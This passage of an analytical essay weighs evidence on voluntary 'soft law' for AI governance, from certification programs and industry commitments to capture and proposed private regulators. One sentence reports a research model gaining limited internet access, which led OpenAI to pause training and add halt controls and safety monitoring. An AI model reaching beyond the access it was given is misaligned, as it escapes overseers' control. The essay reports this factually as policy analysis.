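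Forest certification lets a company label wood from well-managed forests. The Forest Stewardship Council, which the World Wildlife Fund and others founded in 1993, covered no more than 5% of the world's forests. All schemes together covered about 11% of forests but 38% of industrial wood. But farmers clear a lot of forest for crops or livestock, and a label on timber gives them no reason to stop. Studies in Mexico and Sweden found no reduction in deforestation or forest degradation from certification.

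LEED awards points to buildings for features such as energy efficiency. By 2020 it had certified 37,840 projects in the United States, equal to about 0.6% of commercial buildings, though its share of new construction was higher. Most certificates were based on design documents, and nobody had to measure the building's energy use after people moved in. In one review, ten studies found that LEED buildings were more efficient in practice and eight did not.

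Coglianese does credit soft law with some successes. Competition seems to have pushed the timber industry's own certification scheme to raise its standards, and the US government now requires LEED Gold for its new buildings, which makes a voluntary standard binding there. He accepts that soft law can be better than nothing, but worries that a weak program may also reduce political support for a stronger law.

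Coglianese had already examined government programs with Jennifer Nash of Harvard Business School. In *Motivating Without Mandates* (2016), they say that a program's effect depends mainly on how many firms join and how much each one changes. Both tend to be low. The EPA's flagship program, Performance Track, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Its members were supposed to be environmental leaders, but the EPA's inspector general found that some had more violations and toxic releases than their sector's average.

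The 33/50 program of the 1990s looked less successful in later studies than it first had. The EPA asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and then by 50%. An early study credited the program with a 28% reduction over its first three years. Later researchers found that firms had made most of the cuts before the program began. Another analysis found no benefit in the chemical industry when it excluded two ozone-depleting substances, which binding rules already required firms to phase out.

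The EPA had also announced plans to regulate most of the 33/50 chemicals. Companies in states with strong environmental groups cut more, perhaps because they had more reason to fear regulation. Coglianese and Nash conclude from this and other cases that voluntary programs work best under the threat of mandatory rules and can be at most a "modest supplement" to regulation.

Awkwardly for Marchant, who recommends soft law because legislatures and regulators can't act in time, firms take soft law most seriously when they expect the government to act. The nanomaterials program suggests that a distant threat of regulation across a whole industry isn't enough. The 33/50 companies, by contrast, knew which chemicals the EPA planned to regulate and under which law.

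### Counting AI programs

For the second stage, Gutierrez and Marchant searched worldwide for soft law on AI. According to *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*, a program was included if it met their definition of soft law, emphasised the governance or management of an AI method or application, and had appeared by 31 December 2019. They found 634 programs, the earliest from 2001. Only 20 came out before 2015, and about 90% date from 2017 to 2019.

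The team described each program using 14 variables and labelled its text with 93 themes and sub-themes. Education and the displacement of workers was the largest theme, with 815 passages. General transparency was the most widespread sub-theme, appearing in 43% of programs. The breakdown of programs by type, from *Soft law 2.0*, is the most useful result for judging Marchant's case.

| Type of program | Number | Share |
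|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendation or strategy | 344 | 54.3% |
| Principles | 158 | 24.9% |
| Standards | 60 | 9.5% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 3.6% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3.3% |
| Certification or voluntary program | 16 | 2.5% |
| Voluntary moratorium or ban | 12 | 1.9% |
| Total | 634 | 100% |

Recommendations, strategies and principles account for 502 programs, or 79%. Standards, codes and certification or voluntary programs make up 99, or about 16%. Marchant's proposals for insurers, buyers and courts mostly rely on these 99, because an outsider needs something fairly specific to check. The 16% is only a rough estimate of how many programs are specific enough, since a few principles may also qualify and some codes surely don't.

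Gutierrez and Marchant report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that governments alone created 36% of the programs. Alliances of government, companies and non-profits created another 21%, and companies working with non-profits created 12%. European governments, alone or with partners, created about 81% of Europe's programs, while private companies acting alone created 1.4%. In the United States, governments and companies each created a little under a quarter on their own. More than half of all programs came from the US, Europe or international organisations, and very few came from sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia.

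These figures are evidence against critics' view that soft law is the same as industry self-regulation. They also show how broad the definition is, since a national AI strategy and a certification scheme each count as one program.

Only about 30% of the programs publicly mention any way of enforcing or implementing them. Gutierrez and Marchant classify these mechanisms as internal or external, and as levers or roles. Internal mechanisms use the organisation's own resources, while external ones involve outsiders. Levers are actions the organisation can take, and roles are the people it puts in charge of them.

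| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Levers | Staff training, procedures, commitments, indicators, a budget | Verification by a third party, pressure on suppliers and other partners |
| Roles | Champions, dedicated units, committees, commitment from top executives | Outside committees |

A bank that adopts AI principles could take internal steps, such as training its staff and appointing an ethics officer. It could also hire an auditor and publish the findings. An outsider has much more reason to trust the audit, because the bank can quietly ignore its own ethics officer.

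The 30% figure partly reflects which programs the database includes. A strategy that urges universities to train more engineers can't be enforced against anyone, and 82% of the programs aim to influence people outside the organisation that wrote them. On the other hand, the database counts an enforcement mechanism if the text mentions it, whether or not anyone has used it.

The study's main limit is that Gutierrez and Marchant coded documents, so their results can't show whether anyone behaved differently. A company with an impressive ethics committee on paper looks better in the database than one that runs strict checks and publishes nothing about them.

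The count also stops in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it misses the commitments AI companies have made since 2023. It can't show which soft law later became binding, either. For example, the EU published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, and *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the London legal research institute BIICL, traces several requirements of the AI Act back to them.

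Other researchers have made narrower counts. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena analysed 84 documents in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), and Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023). Both teams studied the documents' contents, so their reviews don't supply the missing evidence about conduct.

The Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours limited government, paid for the Arizona State project. The university's record for *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence* lists a grant of $460,000 from September 2019 to June 2022, and a second record lists another $430,000 for a follow-up project that ended in August 2024. An article from Marchant's project in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* states that the funder "had no role" in study design, data collection, analysis or the decision to publish.

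There is no sign that the funding biased the results. The project published Coglianese's sceptical article and reported that most AI programs lack any enforcement mechanism. The funding may have had more influence on the choice of question. ASU News describes the project as studying soft law as an alternative to traditional frameworks "that can hinder innovation", which assumes one of the points in dispute.

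### Soft Law 2.0

Gutierrez and Marchant concluded from the 30% figure that programs should include incentives and compliance mechanisms from the start, or they may never take effect and may look like "ethics washing". They call this Soft Law 2.0, a name they used again for an article in the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology* (Marchant and Gutierrez 2023).

An incentive gives an organisation a reason to comply, and a mechanism is how it does so. Gutierrez (2021), in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, says that once an organisation believes that enforcing a program is in its interest, it can build the mechanisms. Under Soft Law 2.0, a code for hiring software might require an annual outside audit, and large employers might agree to buy only from vendors that pass.

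The count shows that mechanisms are rare in AI soft law, but it doesn't show that they work. Testing whether they work would require comparing the conduct of organisations in programs with and without them. The OECD post itself calls for more experimentation and research on which combinations work best.

Coglianese's cases are the closest thing to a test of Soft Law 2.0. ISO 14001, forest certification and LEED already had much of what it prescribes, including written criteria, outside certifiers and a label or certificate that could improve a firm's reputation. Few of the intended firms joined, and the measured benefits were small or disputed. A defender could fairly reply that the incentives were too weak, since most customers never insisted on a certificate.

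Stronger incentives create a problem that Coglianese and Nash call the "participation paradox". Governments that offer firms a valuable reward want only deserving firms to get it, so they add entry requirements and paperwork. As a result, the programs with the best rewards tend to attract the fewest members. A Soft Law 2.0 program with a serious audit could easily attract few members too, unless a buyer or insurer made it hard for firms to stay out.

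Low participation may matter less for the most capable AI models, because only a handful of companies build them and one program could cover nearly all of those companies. It is harder to determine how much a company changes after signing.

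## How AI companies and standard-setters have behaved

In his 2021 essay for Carnegie Council, Marchant conceded that guidelines work better when every company has its own reason to follow them, such as making its products compatible with others or improving its reputation. He wrote that AI is harder because some guidelines, such as a rule against deploying ways to manipulate people, would hurt profits. If he is right, AI companies can be expected to break promises more often when keeping them would reduce profits.

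### The White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to report what their models can and can't do. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

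Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator where they found public evidence that it had complied. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

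The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The scores for individual promises are more relevant to Marchant's prediction.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (out of 16) |
|---|---:|
| Report the model's capabilities | 16 |
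| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses of the model | 15 |
| Red-team the model internally | 7 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Cover every listed risk in red-teaming | 2 |
| Share non-public risk information with government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Wang and colleagues didn't rate the promises by how hard they were to keep, but companies mostly did better on the easier ones. All 16 companies reported their capabilities, which is close to advertising, and all 16 met the forum indicator just by belonging to one government-run consortium. Only five reported safety evaluations. The two reporting promises make the most useful comparison because both require publication, so a company can't have kept either one in private.

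Two results fit less well. Helping citizens understand AI must be among the easiest promises to keep, yet no company earned the point for it, perhaps because the wording is so vague. Companies also did well at labelling AI-generated audio and images, which takes real engineering. The eight companies that make such models averaged 84% on that commitment. (The average for all 16 is 92%, but companies that make no audio or images got their points automatically.) Six of the eight help steer the coalition behind the main labelling standard. A label is also more useful when many companies use the same one, so labelling is close to the kind of case where Marchant expected guidelines to work.

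Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results, entirely because the lower figure gives Palantir zero and the higher one gives it full marks. Either figure is poor evidence that companies break promises that are hard to keep, because a developer has strong commercial reasons to guard its weights and good security reasons not to describe how.

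That problem affects much of the study. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study has no baseline either, so a high score doesn't show that a company changed its behaviour because of the promise.

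### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

Publishing a safety framework is the easy part, but eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, hadn't done it by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, and IBM, Samsung and the French company Mistral are also missing from it. Publishing a framework may be riskier than it seems, since critics and courts can quote it.

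Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve published safety frameworks. They work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0% to 100%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

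These scores can't be compared with those for the White House commitments. Stelling and colleagues used a standard they call aspirational to grade what companies promised in their frameworks, and didn't check what the companies did. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The grades are somewhat dated, because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

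The grading shows that companies have hedged their most demanding promise. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss major steps like pausing development, which makes their commitments hard to break. It is often unclear who has the final say. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together.

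xAI gives an example of conduct. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Its draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. The final version, published the next month, had no such thresholds.

An outside reviewer could check conduct more systematically. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests first turning each broad commitment into concrete controls, because reviewers would otherwise have to interpret vague promises themselves. This would help with a promise to run a certain test before release, but not much with a promise to pause "as appropriate", unless the company first agreed on what would make a pause appropriate.

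### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's recent conduct counts against the prediction, because the company twice held back work on its most capable models when no law required it to.

The first pause came in August 2026, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches this threshold needs safeguards even during development. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring system raises the computing cost of the work it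 covers by about a fifth.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. It covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, the kind of structured argument that UL 4600 calls for from car makers, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

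During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the first ones may fall well short of what an aviation regulator would accept.

OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But both pauses were short and followed incidents that gave OpenAI its own reasons to act. Congress was also considering frontier AI bills at the time, and Coglianese and Nash found that voluntary programs work best under the threat of legislation. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not follow its lead. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued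 that its existing guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

No outsider could have used OpenAI's voluntary commitments to start the September pause, extend it or set the conditions for ending it. Even inside the company, the *Preparedness Framework* lets executives reject the safety group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the executives' decisions.

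The FTC could act if OpenAI had lied to the public about the pause. California could fine the company up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Enforcement may depend largely on which document OpenAI puts its new practices in. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers practices tied to legal requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework* covers the company's own approach, including practices that go further than the law. A promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework* would probably be harder to enforce.

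### How industry capture would work

The people who know most about a new technology usually work for the companies that sell it. Those companies can pay staff to sit on a standards committee for years, and they often supply the first draft. Even when everyone acts in good faith, the committee then tends to write down what its members already do, so firms can comply without changing much.

Legislators may then see a standard in place and turn to other problems. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* warns that self-regulation can dampen political support for binding rules, though Fathom has a stake in the argument because it promotes a system of independent verifiers. The evidence that self-regulation delays legislation is also mixed. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and Congress still hasn't passed a frontier AI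 law, but party politics could explain that just as well. California legislators, by contrast, built SB 53 on frameworks that companies had already written.

There is better evidence about who drafts the standards. JTC 21 is the European committee writing standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies, and 9% represented civil society. These figures cover committee members, while national standards bodies cast the formal votes. The imbalance is still a concern because much of a standard's content is settled in drafting, long before the vote. But the figures don't show that the resulting standards are weak. Showing that would require comparing drafts and finding that company members had removed or softened particular requirements.

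Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that many decisions about AI involve values as well as engineering. Suppose a committee has to decide how much less accurate a hiring tool may be for one group of applicants than for another. Engineers can measure the gap, but they have no special authority to say how large a gap is fair. If the committee is private, voters who dislike its decision can't remove its members. Hadfield and Clark call this a democratic deficit, and their objection would hold even if every committee member were honest.

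They think governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, so they don't want to return all of the work to legislatures. Under their proposal, government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate or no unjustified disparity in hiring, and license private regulators that could show they achieve it. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Ball's plan also relies on licensed private bodies, but developers could choose whether to join.

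This would return the choice about fairness to elected officials. It is less convincing for catastrophic risks, because a government can judge a private regulator by the number of car accidents but can't wait for catastrophes to happen before deciding whether a regulator is effective. Like Ball's certifiers, the private regulators could compete by being lenient, and Hadfield and Clark also rely on government audits to prevent this.

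### Replies to the capture objection

Marchant accepts that industry often dominates committees that are formally open to everyone. As Avraham explains in Jotwell, he responds that a standard's weight in court should depend on the quality of the process behind it and on whether people see it as legitimate. A standard that car makers wrote for themselves would then protect them less than one that safety groups had helped to shape, which gives companies a reason to include other groups. But a judge would need to find out who actually influenced the text, which is difficult when a committee works in private, and the rule has no effect until somebody sues.

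In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania's law school reply that critics of standards commit the "nirvana fallacy", a term they borrow from the economist Harold Demsetz for rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an unattainable one. They concede that standards bodies are susceptible to capture, but they think good institutional design and government support can manage it. Like Marchant, they call their preferred option second-best.

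Marchant and Wallach are right that soft law should be compared with real legislatures and agencies, which companies also lobby. But their optimism draws on digital technologies such as the internet, where standards have worked very well. The body that writes many of the internet's core protocols lets anyone join its mailing lists and meetings. Companies also have a strong reason to follow those protocols, because otherwise their products can't communicate with anyone else's. With a safety standard, a company may get to market sooner by ignoring it. Open membership could make an AI safety standard fairer, but it wouldn't give companies the same reason to comply.

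Other proposals would add penalties. In *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026), Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, expects industry self-regulation to be a primary form of AI governance in the United States in the near term, because Congress is slow and the Supreme Court has weakened federal agencies. Gavoor favours self-regulatory organisations that write rulebooks, audit their members and punish violations, for instance by withdrawing certification or market access. The federal government could reinforce them through its purchasing.

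The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, works out how a version for AI could resist capture:

- Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three seats.
- The supervising agency would have to approve every rule, and could impose its own if the organisation failed to produce an adequate one.
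- Money would come from a charge on computing providers, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its funding.
- Enforcement staff would audit developers, and the agency could sanction the organisation itself for neglecting enforcement.

Membership would be compulsory, and the rules would be legally binding on members. That answers most of the complaints about weak enforcement, but it does so by turning soft law into hard law. Congress would have to pass a statute to create the full system, so the proposal would face the same kind of delay that led Marchant to soft law.

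Gavoor sees antitrust law as the main legal limit on private governance. Competitors who agree to slow down together can look like a cartel, even if they do it for safety. The issue is practical. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs at a staff meeting in September. Thomas would have Congress create an antitrust exception for safety coordination, but the largest developers might then use safety rules to keep out smaller ones.

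Companies also try to shape hard law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company is pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic circulated its own confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

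Capture is a reason to worry about both soft law and legislation. Legislation has the advantage that a bill must eventually become public and voters can remove the people who pass it. Anthropic's critics saw the company's draft early only because someone leaked it.

### When government uses soft law to coerce

Free-market critics worry more about officials imposing rules informally than about companies writing weak rules for themselves. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Limits of ‘Soft Law’ Approach to Tech Regulation* discusses guidance documents that are supposedly optional but that agencies treat as law. Wayne Crews of the institute calls them "regulatory dark matter". An agency that writes a binding rule must usually publish a draft, take comments and defend the result in court. It can often skip those steps when it issues guidance, yet a company that depends on the agency's goodwill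 may not dare to ignore the guidance. The institute concludes that government should rigorously enforce the rules that are necessary and leave the rest to voluntary bodies.

This objection applies to much of what Marchant studies, since governments wrote many of the programs in his database. Events in 2026 make it more pressing. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model after release, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Export controls are hard law, but the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Outsiders had no formal chance to comment on the terms, and other developers couldn't easily tell how to avoid the same treatment.

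Marchant and Wallach's committee could threaten legislation, which is a milder form of pressure. Such a threat is easier to defend than a private deal with an agency, since legislators would still have to debate and pass the law in public. The two main objections to soft law conflict here, though. Critics of weak enforcement want officials to press companies harder, and the record of older voluntary programs suggests that this works. But more pressure makes a program less voluntary, which strengthens the case for giving companies and the public the procedural rights that come with a binding rule.
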